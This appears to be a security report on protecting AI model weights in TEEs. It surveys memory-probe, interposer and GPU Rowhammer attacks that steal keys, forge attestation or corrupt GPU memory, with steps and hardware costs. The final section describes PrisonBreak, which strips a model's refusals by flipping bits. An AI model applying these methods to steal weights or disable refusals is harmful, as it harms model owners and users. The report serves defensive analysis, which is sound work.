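None of the servers or GPUs in these studies has an integrity tree, so a loss of 2 per cent comes from isolating the virtual machine and encrypting its links, not from checking that memory is current. Asad and Grunseid list replay among the attacks that TDX detects, but they tested only the hardware's speed, and Intel itself does not claim that TDX detects replay.

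The measured losses also can't be ranked against the simulated ones, because they cover different sources of overhead. The estimate of about 2 per cent for a compact tree over a model's weights covers only the extra memory traffic. The measured slowdown of 5.5 to 10.7 per cent for Llama2 on TDX includes the delay of decryption and the overhead of running a virtual machine, both of which would also slow a server with a tree. For GPUs, encrypting and checking an accelerator's own memory added 3 to 5 per cent in simulations of MGX, whereas the losses on Blackwell come mainly from the links outside the package.

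The measurements suggest that an integrity tree over main memory would slow a GPU server very little. Once the weights are in HBM, the GPU generates text without reading them from main memory. During loading, the encrypted link carries only about 11 GB/s in a single session, a small fraction of what a server's memory channels can deliver, leaving plenty of bandwidth for counters and tree nodes. The same tree would slow a model running on the CPU much more, because the CPU reads the weights from main memory for every token.

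## Experiments that read encrypted memory traffic

The servers in those benchmarks encrypt main memory without counters, which helps keep them fast. In 2025, researchers exploited the missing counters to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD servers, using probes that only recorded memory traffic. They did not read any model weights, but a thief with the right stolen key could probably obtain the key that decrypts the weights from the owner's key management service (KMS).

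### Membuster: reading addresses

A probe on a memory channel can record addresses as well as data. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) describes Membuster, an attack that extracts information from the addresses alone. It targeted an Intel processor with the first SGX engine, which encrypts data in counter mode and checks it against an integrity tree. The processor still sends every address in plaintext because ordinary DRAM chips have no circuits to decrypt addresses.

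Lee and colleagues attacked two programs running inside SGX. The addresses read by Hunspell, a spell checker, depend on the words in the user's document, while those read by Memcached, a data store, depend on which items its users request. They report that a single uninterrupted run leaked most of the sensitive data with high accuracy.

Their attacker needs physical access before the machine starts, good knowledge of the victim program and, for the stronger version of the attack, root access. A probe cannot see reads that the processor serves from its caches, so the researchers had to make more of the useful reads go to DRAM without causing interference that the victim could detect. Defences against spying software on the same machine mostly divide up the cache or watch for interruptions, and they don't help against a probe outside the chip.

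Memory addresses reveal much less about a model's weights than about a document. Most language models read all their weights in the same order for every token, so the addresses show the size and position of each layer but not the values of its weights. With a mixture-of-experts model, they would also show which weights each token used.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered the first-layer weights of a neural network in SGX from its memory accesses, with an average error below 1 per cent. Activation functions are simple calculations that a network applies to each layer's results, and some common implementations read different parts of memory depending on their input. The attack used a hostile operating system to observe these accesses. A probe on the memory channel would detect only those that missed the cache. Model owners can prevent this leak by using code whose memory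 accesses don't depend on the data.

### WireTap: reading keys from DDR4

Repeated ciphertext can reveal the underlying data. WireTap, a 2025 paper from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targeted the server version of SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. These processors use AES-XTS, which always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext.

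Programs process secret keys in small steps, so each intermediate result has only a few possible values. If an observer can work out some of those values, each recurring ciphertext reveals another piece of the secret. Intel describes the resulting mapping as a dictionary that translates ciphertext into plaintext.

The researchers used this to recover the key an SGX server uses to sign its attestation reports. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they needed physical access to the server and a probe that anyone could build from second-hand electronics for under $1,000.

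The stolen key mattered most to blockchain services that let strangers run their servers. Two of these services, Secret Network and Crust, relied on attestation to verify that one user's server could not tamper with computations or data passing to another's (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*). With a stolen key, an operator could run everything outside SGX and still send reports that the services would accept.

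### TEE.fail: reading keys from DDR5

WireTap left open whether newer servers were safer, since DDR5 memory is faster and harder to observe. Within weeks, Chuang and colleagues, including several of the WireTap researchers, answered this in TEE.fail by recording DDR5 traffic on a fifth-generation Xeon and an AMD server with Zen 5 processors.

On the Intel server, the researchers recovered the provisioning certification key, which certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. SGX and TDX both depend on this key, so stealing it defeats attestation for both. The researchers needed to observe only one signing operation because Intel's signature scheme, ECDSA, uses a fresh secret number for each signature, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the signing key.

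On the AMD server, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential VM. OpenSSL's signing code is "constant-time", meaning its running time and the memory addresses it uses don't depend on the key. This design would have protected the keys against an attack like Membuster, but it does not stop ciphertexts from repeating.

The attacker needs control of the operating system kernel as well as access to the memory modules. Chuang and colleagues could observe only one memory channel, although The Hacker News (2025) wrote that the device can inspect all memory traffic inside a DDR5 server. An Intel server in confidential mode has at least sixteen channels, so they used their control of the kernel to route the data they wanted through the one they could observe. The device only records traffic and could not put old data back into memory,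 so an attacker could not use it to replay the copied ciphertext, contrary to what Goodin's article suggests.

### The fall in price

Earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, a figure that Chuang and colleagues call vastly overestimated. It comes from a survey of commercial equipment that Lee and colleagues did for Membuster. They found one analyser on sale at that price and two others for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so even in 2019 someone who needed the equipment only briefly could have paid a small fraction of $170,000. The price has fallen by a factor of 170 compared with buying that analyser, but only by a factor of six to eight compared with a month's rental.

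The more important change may be that hobbyists can get the equipment. They can buy the parts second-hand without dealing with a specialist supplier, and one version of the TEE.fail device fits in a 17-inch briefcase, according to Goodin. The $1,000 does not include a server to attack, and the attack also requires skill. The Hacker News found no evidence in October 2025 that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

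### From a stolen key to model weights

A thief who wants a company's weights can buy their own server with a genuine Intel processor instead of attacking the company's server. With root access and as much time as they like, they can extract the processor's certification key at home. They can then use the key on any computer, including one with another manufacturer's processor, to forge reports that appear to come from a fully updated Intel machine.

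An owner who runs a model on GPUs would normally ask for a GPU report too. According to Goodin, NVIDIA's reports are not tied to the particular virtual machine using the GPU, so an attacker can use a valid report from a GPU elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues tested this with dstack, a tool for running applications in TDX virtual machines. They ran two applications, a front end for a language model and a host for programming notebooks, without any protection, and the NVIDIA check still passed.

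The table separates what the researchers demonstrated from what follows only by inference.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Recover a certification key from a fully trusted Intel server | Demonstrated |
| Sign false reports for unprotected software | Demonstrated |
| Pass the GPU check with a report from another computer | Demonstrated |
| Run GPU workloads outside protection while the checks pass | Demonstrated with two applications |
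| Obtain secrets from a service that trusts the reports | Demonstrated on a copy of BuilderNet, a blockchain service |
| Obtain the data key for a model's weights from the owner's KMS | Inferred |
| Decrypt a stolen copy of the weights file | Inferred |

BuilderNet is the closest test of the most important step, the release of secrets to a server that presents a valid report. The researchers showed that an operator with a stolen key could obtain BuilderNet's configuration secrets. A KMS that releases a data key on the same evidence should be vulnerable to the same attack. To get the weights, the thief would also need network access to the KMS, a copy of the encrypted weights file, and possibly a login, which a careful owner may require as well as a report.

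An attacker could also take a secret directly from the owner's server. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from the enclave of a Secret Network server and used it to obtain the network's master key, without forging a report. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the confidential VM holds a temporary private key that decrypts the data key. If the VM's software handles that key in the same repetitive way, a probe could probably recover it. This would require physical access to the server that runs the model and control of its kernel, which are much harder to get than on a machine at home.

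### HyperTheft: aiming at the model itself

In *HyperTheft* (2024), published a year before WireTap, Yuan, Liu and colleagues tried to steal a model through ciphertext patterns without trying to recover the encryption key. The weights' ciphertext stays fixed while a model runs, but the model's intermediate results change and depend on the weights. HyperTheft records which writes to each address repeat the previous ciphertext and feeds this record into a neural network, which produces weights for a substitute model.

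The attacker first trains this neural network on their own models and data. They have to know what type of input the victim model accepts, such as chest X-rays, and whether it chooses between categories or predicts a number, but they don't need to know its structure or send it any queries. They also need access to the ciphertext. HyperTheft assumes that a hostile host can read it with software, as was possible on AMD's processors at the time, or with a probe.

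The substitutes worked well on small tasks. In tests with two categories, where random guessing is right half the time, they reached 77 to 97 per cent accuracy, against 90 to 98 per cent for the originals. With ten categories, one simple substitute for ResNet, an image network, reached only 68 to 73 per cent, but a vote among 21 substitutes reached 91 to 94 per cent.

Several conditions made the task easier. For ViT, a larger image model, Yuan and colleagues recovered only the attention layers and treated the rest as public. They simulated the recordings for the smaller models because the recording tool did not yet support AMD's current firmware. They say the simulated recordings matched real ones for programs that could be both simulated and recorded.

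Despite the substitute's accuracy, the method also copies little of the victim. It compresses each recording into 64 numbers and generates all the substitute's weights from them. At four bytes each, these numbers hold 256 bytes of information about the victim. This may be enough for the generator to select which of many similar image tasks to solve, because it has already learned about images from the attacker's data. But 256 bytes could not hold the contents of a 140 GB language model, and Yuan and colleagues did not test the method on one.

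Three things have changed since 2024:

- **Access by software.** AMD's newest processors can hide ciphertext from the host, so an attacker there needs a probe. HyperTheft still worked when the recording missed 63 of every 64 writes, but a probe on one channel would miss whole ranges of addresses, which is a different kind of gap.
- **Larger models on CPUs.** Yuan and colleagues considered even ViT too large to put entirely in a TEE. TDX can now protect a whole 70-billion-parameter model on a CPU, with its intermediate results in DRAM.
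- **Confidential GPUs.** A model on a confidential GPU keeps most of its intermediate results in HBM, where a probe on the server's DDR5 memory cannot see them.

### Which defences work against a probe

Counter-mode encryption removes the repeated ciphertext that WireTap and TEE.fail depend on. Lee and colleagues obtained only addresses from a processor that used counter mode, while WireTap and TEE.fail later obtained keys from servers that did not use it. The experiments had different aims, so they are not a controlled comparison, but their results are consistent with the mathematics of counter mode.

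Counter mode keeps data confidential from a probe that only records traffic, even without an integrity tree, because such a probe cannot roll back a counter. Adding a tree to memory encrypted with AES-XTS would not protect it from the same probe, because writing the same data to the same address would still produce the same ciphertext. The 28-bit MAC in TDX's cryptographic integrity mode does not stop this kind of attack either, since the probe changes nothing and no integrity check fails.

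An integrity tree doesn't hide memory addresses either, as Membuster showed on a processor that had one. Oblivious RAM, a technique that disguises which data a program is accessing, would hide them but slow the program considerably. Encrypting the addresses would require decryption circuits in the memory chips, which Lee and colleagues expect to be expensive. An owner of weights has little reason to use either defense if the model reads its weights in a fixed order.

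AMD's ciphertext hiding only stops software from reading the ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues extracted OpenSSL keys from a processor that supports the feature, which confirms that ciphertext hiding doesn't protect against a probe.

Intel has told the researchers that it cannot add counters to existing processors through an update. Software can imitate counters by placing a changing 64-bit number beside every 64 bits of data, so that no 16-byte block repeats. This doubles the memory the data needs, which is acceptable for a few kilobytes of keys but would turn 140 GB of weights into 280 GB. The benefit would also be small, because weights don't change.

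Owners can also have their KMS check whether a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only listed processors, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. Either check would reject a report signed with a key from a thief's own server. A thief who attached a probe to a listed server could still steal a key that the KMS accepts, and keep using it after removing the probe. Several blockchain services have begun to adopt such checks, and Secret Network now admits only servers on a list.

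### The manufacturers' replies

Intel took the same position on both attacks. It told Chuang and colleagues that their work extended WireTap to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but that physical attacks of this type remained out of scope. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would significantly raise the total cost of owning a server, and that the company was still looking for a better balance. Intel also advises customers to consider who has physical control of a machine. A platform's owner can identify which platform certificates belong to its servers, which would let a KMS reject reports from all others.

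AMD said it plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. It told Goodin that modern data centres have other layers of security.

NVIDIA said that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs. The TDX controls offer little reassurance, because TEE.fail forged the reports that TDX uses to prove it is protecting a machine. NVIDIA's reply therefore depends on physical controls, which a customer cannot confirm from a report that a thief could have signed elsewhere. TEE.fail also contradicts NVIDIA's claim, quoted by Goodin, that its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

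## Experiments that alter or roll back encrypted memory

The probes in WireTap and TEE.fail only recorded traffic. Between late 2024 and September 2026, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and several partner institutions published three attacks that change what encrypted memory contains: BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop. In all three, the processor accepts old ciphertext as current. The attacker must already control the host's software and usually needs brief physical access to the memory modules.

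### BadRAM: two addresses for one memory cell

When a server starts, it reads each memory module's capacity from a small configuration chip on the module, called the SPD chip. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) changed the stored capacity. If a 16 GB module reports 32 GB, the processor uses addresses for memory that does not exist. The module ignores the extra address bit, so each memory cell has two addresses, the second of which is called an alias.

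A TEE uses access restrictions to keep out hostile software (Wilke, 2025), but an alias gets around them. AMD's reverse map table can list a confidential VM as the owner of a page and the hypervisor as the owner of the page's alias. The processor then lets the hypervisor write to the alias, which changes the VM's memory. The hypervisor can't choose the new plaintext because it doesn't have the key, but it can put back ciphertext that it copied earlier.

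The researchers used this to forge attestation. An AMD server keeps a hash of each VM's initial software in encrypted memory and includes it in the attestation report. *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* explains that an attacker can record the hash of a genuine VM, start a modified one, and replace its hash with the genuine one. The attestation report then identifies the modified VM as genuine. According to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, the equipment cost less than $10 and the attack made it possible to insert backdoors into any VM protected by SEV.

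AMD rated BadRAM a medium-severity vulnerability, with a score of 5.4 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed*. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists the company's third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors as affected. AMD gave server manufacturers new firmware and advised customers to buy modules with locked SPD chips.

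An attacker can create memory aliases without physical access if the module's SPD chip is unlocked. Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) reports that researchers at Birmingham and Durham did this in August 2026 with a script on Windows 11 computers. They read data from isolated areas of Windows that even an administrator should not be able to reach. The team estimated that product lines with unlocked chips make up more than half of the market for high-performance consumer memory. That estimate does not cover server modules, but an owner of model weights could reasonably ask a cloud company whether its modules are locked.

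#### Two generations of SGX

De Meulemeester and colleagues also tried BadRAM on Intel processors, and this is the closest thing to an experimental test of an integrity tree. On the original SGX, which has a tree, an alias revealed which encrypted lines a program was writing but did not allow the rollback that worked on AMD. Restoring an old line would have caused the engine that Gueron describes to lock the memory controller at the next read.

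Scalable SGX has no tree, but it resisted BadRAM too, as did TDX. *Rogue Memory* explains that trusted firmware on these machines checks the protected memory for aliases at start-up, and that extra data stored in DRAM records whether each address is protected. These defences block one way of putting stale data into memory, whereas the tree detects stale data however it got there. The experiment could not show this difference because BadRAM's aliases already exist when the server starts, which is when the firmware checks for them.

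### Battering RAM: an alias that appears after the check

Battering RAM, published in 2025, creates its aliases after the server has started. During startup, its interposer board passes all traffic through unchanged, so the firmware finds nothing wrong. The attacker then switches the board into a mode that alters address signals and redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to the researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The board cost under $50 and works only with DDR4 memory.

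The experiments targeted Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP. KU Leuven says the attack requires limited physical access to a server's motherboard. TDX was not a practical target because Intel introduced it with processors that use DDR5.

According to Keysight (2025), the attackers could read and write any SGX enclave's memory as plaintext, while on AMD they falsified a VM's attestation. This difference probably comes from the encryption keys. All enclaves on a Scalable SGX processor share one key, so an attacker can keep a victim's ciphertext at some address, assign that address to their own enclave, and let the enclave decrypt it. Each AMD VM has its own key, so one VM's ciphertext decrypts to noise in another. An attacker on AMD therefore gains more from restoring an old value, such as a launch hash, to its original address.

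Intel suggested its cryptographic integrity (CI) mode as additional protection against attacks that use aliases. Intel says the mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, so it does not protect the third-generation servers that Battering RAM broke.

AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it would release no mitigation because the attack was outside its threat model. In December 2025 it did release fixes for another physical attack that it considers out of scope, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. New firmware could fix that flaw, but it cannot add a freshness check to a memory controller built without one.

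### DDRop: writes that never reach memory

DDR5 modules receive their commands in a new format, which makes Battering RAM's aliases impractical. This protected newer servers for about a year. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* that an attacker can instead leave stale data in DDR5 by suppressing writes.

A DDR5 module checks each command for transmission errors. If it finds one, it discards the command and alerts the processor. The DDRop interposer makes a write command look faulty and blocks the alert. The module therefore keeps the old ciphertext, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. At the next read, the old ciphertext decrypts correctly because its key and address have not changed.

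The parts for one board cost $159 when the team ordered enough for ten, not counting labour or development. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the board, as well as control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. After that, they can carry out the attack entirely in software. A technician or someone in the supply chain could swap in a modified module, and a government could compel a data centre to give it access.

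DDRop affects TDX, Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP. Researchers quoted in The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) say it is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

#### From a stale page table to any address

A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical addresses in DRAM. A hypervisor that controlled a confidential VM's page tables could remap the VM's memory, so in TDX a piece of trusted firmware called the TDX module manages the tables instead. The module keeps them in DRAM, encrypted under the VM's own key.

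The attack starts with a confidential VM that belongs to the attacker.

1. The attacker arranges for a page of memory to contain ciphertext that will decrypt, under this VM's key, to page-table entries of their choice. The simplest way would be for the VM to write the entries there itself while the page is ordinary memory.
2. The hypervisor asks the TDX module to use the page as a new page table for the same VM.
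3. The TDX module fills the page with empty entries. The interposer drops these writes.
4. The processor reads the page table, decrypts the stale entries and follows them.

The attacker's VM can now reach any physical address in the machine. The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests and does not depend on a bug in the victim's software.

In TDX's default mode, logical integrity (LI), the only other check is the ownership tag on each line. The tag does not record which VM wrote the line, so an attacker who works through a confidential VM passes the check. Google (2023) had already discussed memory corruption under LI mode in a security review of TDX and listed control structures among the possible targets.

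#### Switching a victim to debug mode

An attacker's VM that reaches a victim's memory still cannot read it, because the VM decrypts the lines with the wrong key and gets noise. The researchers therefore changed the victim's settings. The TDX module keeps a control structure for each VM, with a debug flag that determines whether the hypervisor may inspect the VM's memory. The flag is off on production machines.

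The attacker's VM overwrites the part of the structure that holds the debug flag. Decrypting the new contents with the victim's key produces random bits, so each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of turning the flag on. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 97 per cent.

The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in plaintext through the official debugging interface. Afterwards, the attacker restores the control structure's original ciphertext without needing the victim's key. Under AES-XTS, decrypting a line with any key and encrypting the result with the same key at the same address gives back the original ciphertext, so the attacker's VM can restore it by writing back the noise it first read. The victim keeps running, and its attestation report does not change.

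This attack works only in LI mode. In CI mode, the processor also checks a 28-bit MAC, and this check fails when the processor reads a line with a different VM's key from the one used to write it. The attacker would need both the MAC and flag checks to pass by chance, which has a probability of about one in 537 million per attempt, and each failure would stop the victim.

#### Forging a launch measurement

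The other attack on TDX works in both modes because it does not interfere with other VMs. When a confidential VM starts, the TDX module hashes the VM's initial contents and stores the result, called the launch measurement, in the VM's control structure.

The attacker starts a VM with any software they choose. The VM's control structure is encrypted under the same key as the rest of its memory, so once the VM can access any address, it can write to the structure in plaintext. The VM replaces its launch measurement with that of a trusted program and requests a report. The TDX module produces a valid report with the false measurement. In CI mode, every MAC is correct because the processor computed each one under the right key.

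#### The more limited effect on AMD

De Meulemeester and colleagues report weaker results on SEV-SNP than on TDX. An SEV-SNP VM can keep using old memory contents after a dropped write, but they report page-table control and forged attestation only for TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* also describes the impact on AMD as more limited.

The design of SEV-SNP explains part of the difference. The hypervisor manages the tables that map a VM's pages to physical memory, and the processor checks those mappings against the reverse map table, so an attacker has no encrypted page tables like Intel's to replace. Stale memory could still put a program on AMD at risk if the program depends on the latest value of a counter, permission or key and the write of that value is lost. The reverse map table is also in DRAM, and another 2026 attack, Fabricked,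 gained full access to VMs after making the processor discard the writes that set up this table. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that Fabricked needed only software, and AMD released a fix.

Both manufacturers acknowledged the DDRop findings and placed the attack outside their threat models because it requires physical access. SC Media reports that no simple software patch can fix it.

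### Testing the attacks against a MAC and a tree

In these experiments, only the machine with the original SGX had an integrity tree, so the effect of stronger protection on the other attacks has to be inferred from how that protection is constructed. The table below assumes that MAC keys are assigned the way encryption keys are today, with one for each confidential VM but a single one for all SGX enclaves. "Alarm" again ignores the tiny chance of a lucky guess.

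| Step in the attack | MAC bound to the address | MAC and integrity tree | When the processor detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM: the hypervisor overwrites a VM's line with noise | Alarm | Alarm | When the VM next reads the line from DRAM |
| BadRAM: the attacker restores an old launch hash | Depends on where the MAC is stored | Alarm | When the processor reads the hash for a report |
| Battering RAM: a victim's old line appears in the attacker's enclave | No alarm | Alarm | When the enclave reads the line |
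| DDRop: stale entries remain in a new page table | No alarm | Alarm | When the processor first reads the table from DRAM |
| DDRop: the attacker's VM overwrites a victim's debug flag | Alarm | Alarm | When the TDX module next reads the flag |
| DDRop: the attacker's VM overwrites its own launch measurement | No alarm | No alarm | Never |

Whether a BadRAM replay works depends on where the MACs are stored. In the original SGX, they occupy ordinary lines of memory, so an attacker can record and restore them through aliases along with the data. In CI mode, they are stored in the error-correction bits, and the memory controller writes them itself. When a hypervisor restores old data through an alias, the controller stores a new MAC for the alias, and the check at the real address fails. Intel is therefore right that CI mode helps against aliases of this kind.

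An interposer that redirects or drops a write doesn't have to restore the old MAC, because the old line and its MAC both stay where the processor put them. The MAC is still valid for the data, the address and the key.

An integrity tree would detect DDRop, like any other suppressed write, when the processor first read the stale page table from DRAM. The check would fail before the attacker's VM gained access to anything.

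The last row of the table shows why that timing matters. Once the attacker's page table is in use, the processor carries out the attacker's writes like any others and updates the counters and MACs to match. The tree would then protect the forged launch measurement as if it were valid. A design that lets programs use data before the check finishes would therefore have to wait for the check to finish before acting on a page-table entry, or at least be able to undo everything that followed from it.

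### Rolling back weights, or stealing the key

None of the three teams rolled back a model, but an attacker could use DDRop to try. Suppose the example model runs on processors, and its owner loads a corrected version into the same memory of a running VM. If an attacker dropped those writes, the old weights would stay in place and decrypt correctly, and CI mode would not detect the rollback.

Rolling back the whole model would be difficult. An interposer sits at a single memory module, and a server in Intel's confidential mode has at least eight modules. With the addresses spread evenly, one board could affect at most 17.5 GB of the model's 140 GB, or about 270 million lines. Eight boards would cost around $1,270 in parts, and they would have to suppress the right writes throughout loading without dropping any that the server needs to keep running. With fewer boards, the VM would end up with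 a mixture of old and new weights. If the new weights were a correction made by light fine-tuning, the two versions might be similar enough for the mixture to work, with part of the correction missing.

On a GPU server, the attacker has to act while the weights pass through main memory, where the VM decrypts them and then encrypts them again for the GPU. If the VM read a stale line between these two steps, it would encrypt the old data with a correct message count, and the GPU would accept it. But loading programs often reuse the same buffer for successive parts of the model, so the stale line would probably come from a different layer and damage the model rather than restore an older version. The owner could detect either outcome by hashing the loaded weights, as Spoczynski and Melara propose, unless an attacker has also corrupted the checking program.

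An attacker with the same board and access could steal the weights much more easily in LI mode by switching the owner's VM to debug mode and copying its memory. If the model runs on the CPU, the copy would include the decrypted weights. If it runs on a GPU, the copy could include the data key for the weights file, or the temporary private key that the VM uses to receive that key.

In CI mode, the attacker could start their own VM on the same server, give it the launch measurement of the owner's serving program, and request the data key from the key management service (KMS). The KMS would find the expected measurement in a correctly signed report and encrypt the data key for the attacker's VM. De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated the forged report but did not test it on a KMS. As with TEE.fail, the attacker would also need the encrypted weights file and access to the KMS.

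This method also defeats the list of approved processors, an important defence against TEE.fail, because a report forged with DDRop comes from a processor on the list and is signed with that processor's genuine key. However, the attacker must install a board in one of the owner's approved servers, whereas a thief using TEE.fail could work at home.

Stale page tables are therefore a greater threat to the owner of the weights than stale weights are, because writing one 4 KB page at the right moment can help an attacker get the key for all 140 GB.

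### What the remedies miss

Boot-time alias checks stop BadRAM because a false capacity in the SPD chip creates aliases from the start. Locking the SPD chip makes the attack harder, though someone with physical access to the module could still replace the chip. Battering RAM passes the checks because it creates its aliases only after they finish. Repeating the checks while the server runs would only partly help, since the attacker controls the hypervisor and could switch off the Battering RAM board whenever a test was due. DDRop creates no aliases, so these checks can't detect it.

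**Interposer detection** looked more promising when DDR5 interposers forced memory to run below its normal speed, which a server could have noticed and reported. DDRop runs at full speed. Firmware might instead send a faulty command on purpose and wait for the module's alert, but a board that blocks alerts only during chosen writes would pass this test. A technician who opens the server could see an interposer in the socket, but would find it much harder to recognise a module with the same circuits built in. A remote customer can't inspect the server in person.

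Trusted firmware could also protect its most important structures by reading them back. After writing the empty page-table entries, the TDX module could read them from DRAM, bypassing the cache, and find the stale entries before the processor used them. Page tables are small enough that this might not add much overhead. But the firmware would need to check every structure that an attacker might exploit, and the customer's own data, including the weights, would remain unprotected.

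CI mode blocks the debug attack and other tampering between VMs, so an owner who relies on TDX has good reason to require it. Intel (2026) describes its integrity value as 29 bits, presumably the 28-bit MAC plus the ownership tag. None of these bits depends on when the processor wrote the line, so CI mode cannot prevent an attacker from forging the measurement of their own VM. That forged measurement is all the attacker needs to request the key.

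## Experiments that corrupt protected data by software alone

An insider with administrator access to a server can corrupt its memory with software, even without the physical access needed to fit an interposer. They can flip stored bits by disturbing the DRAM cells, or exploit a fault in the processor or its firmware so that the trusted part of the machine mishandles the data. A MAC detects flipped bits, but no check in the memory controller can detect a mistake made before the data reaches it.

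### Flipping bits by reading their neighbours

DRAM stores each bit as charge in a capacitor and arranges the capacitors in rows. To read a bit, the chip has to open the whole row, which drains a little charge from the rows on either side. The chip restores every row at least once every 32 milliseconds, which is normally soon enough. But a program that opens one row many thousands of times within that period can drain a capacitor in a neighbouring row enough to flip its bit, an effect called Rowhammer. The program never accesses the row it corrupts, so rules about which addresses a program may access don't stop it.

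Memory chips are designed to prevent this by tracking the rows that programs open most often and restoring their neighbours early. Attackers get around this defence by opening more rows than the chip can track.

Rowhammer has affected processors' memory for over a decade, but *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to show it on a separate graphics card. The experiment used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a 48 GB GDDR6 workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Hammering four banks, which are separately operating sections of a memory chip, flipped eight bits. The weakest cells flipped after a program opened one nearby row about 12,300 times.

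They then used the bit flips against five image-recognition models. In their scenario, the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU. The attacker finds a weak cell in their own memory and releases that memory just before the victim loads a model, so that one of the victim's weights is stored in that cell. The models used fp16, a 16-bit format with fewer exponent bits than bf16. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies an ordinary fp16 weight by 65,536, far less than in bf16, but this was enough to cut accuracy from between 57 and 80 per cent to 0.12 per cent or less.

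The attacker did not need to choose the weight. Lin and colleagues tried up to 50 random positions per model, which took about half an hour, and one of the flips destroyed nearly all of a model's accuracy within eight attempts on average. The weak cell's position within the two-byte number mattered much more. Two of the four flips they tested fell in the fraction bits and had almost no effect.

### From GPU memory to the whole server

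The attacks published in 2026 target page tables instead of weights. A GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory, where one flipped bit can make an entry point to a different physical address. If the attacker has placed another of their page tables there, they can rewrite their own mappings and reach all of the GPU's memory. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, showed that the attacker can then change one more field in an entry to read and write the host's memory too. They tested 25 cards and found that nearly every RTX A6000 was vulnerable. The attack Wan describes in *GeForge* instead corrupts the directory that points to the page tables. A single flip is enough for read and write access, and the attack ends with root privileges on the host.

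Both attacks reach the host only if its IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is a unit in the processor that limits which parts of main memory a device may use. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) got past it in *GPUBreach* by corrupting data that the GPU may write and that NVIDIA's driver on the host trusts. This gave an ordinary user's GPU program a root shell. They also copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory. In another test, they changed a single branch in NVIDIA's matrix library, which cut a model's accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to zero. Hashing the weights would not have revealed this change, because the weights were intact.

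*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then caused at least 150 times as many bit flips on the same type of card. Earlier attacks opened every row in a pattern equally often, including the decoys meant to confuse the chip's tracking. GPUThor opens the rows next to the target several times as often as the decoys. The counts below come from the paper's comparison of all five attacks.

| Attack | Flips per GB on the RTX A6000 | Furthest reach | Conditions |
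|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Another program's weights | Error correction off |
| GeForge | 18 | Root on the host | Error correction and IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root on the host | Error correction off |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Host memory | Error correction and IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root on the host | Works with error correction on |

The figure for GDDRHammer corresponds to 95 flips per bank, whereas Hu and colleagues report an average of 129. This difference is small compared with the increase in GPUThor, which flipped up to 377,552 bits per GB on a different card, the A5000.

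On an ordinary server, an attacker with root access to the host can copy every model in memory. A confidential VM is supposed to withstand a hostile host, so root access to its host only gives the attacker the position that the insider had from the start.

#### What is known about HBM

All of these flips occurred in GDDR6 on NVIDIA's Ampere-generation cards. Large models mostly run on GPUs with HBM, and no one has published a Rowhammer attack on those GPUs. GPUHammer produced no flips on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on an A30, several newer Ada cards or a card with GDDR6X.

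However, Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after a row was opened about 20,000 times, not many more than the A6000 needed. HBM may have escaped published attacks so far because its chips track rows differently, or because recent generations correct single flips inside the memory chip, hiding them. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA's security notice on Rowhammer suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. LÆGIS keeps its counters in HBM without an integrity tree, so it depends on HBM continuing to escape such attacks.

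Confidential mode gives some protection of its own because it assigns each GPU to a single VM, so an outside attacker can't run a program on the same GPU as the model. The attacker would first have to get hostile code into the owner's VM, perhaps through a component of the serving software.

### Disabling a model or steering it

One flip in the right bit of almost any weight is enough to wreck a model, but making it misbehave in a chosen way takes more flips, and the attacker has to know which bits to flip. In *PrisonBreak* (2025), Coalson and colleagues removed the trained refusals of open language models with billions of parameters by flipping at most 25 bits. The models still answered ordinary questions about as well as before, so an owner who checked only for nonsensical output would have missed the change. Lin and colleagues list jailbreaking a language model among the earlier results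 of Rowhammer attacks on GPUs.

The attacker finds those 25 bits by analysing a copy of the weights. To sabotage a secret model this precisely, they would first have to steal its weights. Companies that serve an open model, or a lightly fine-tuned version of one, are much more exposed.

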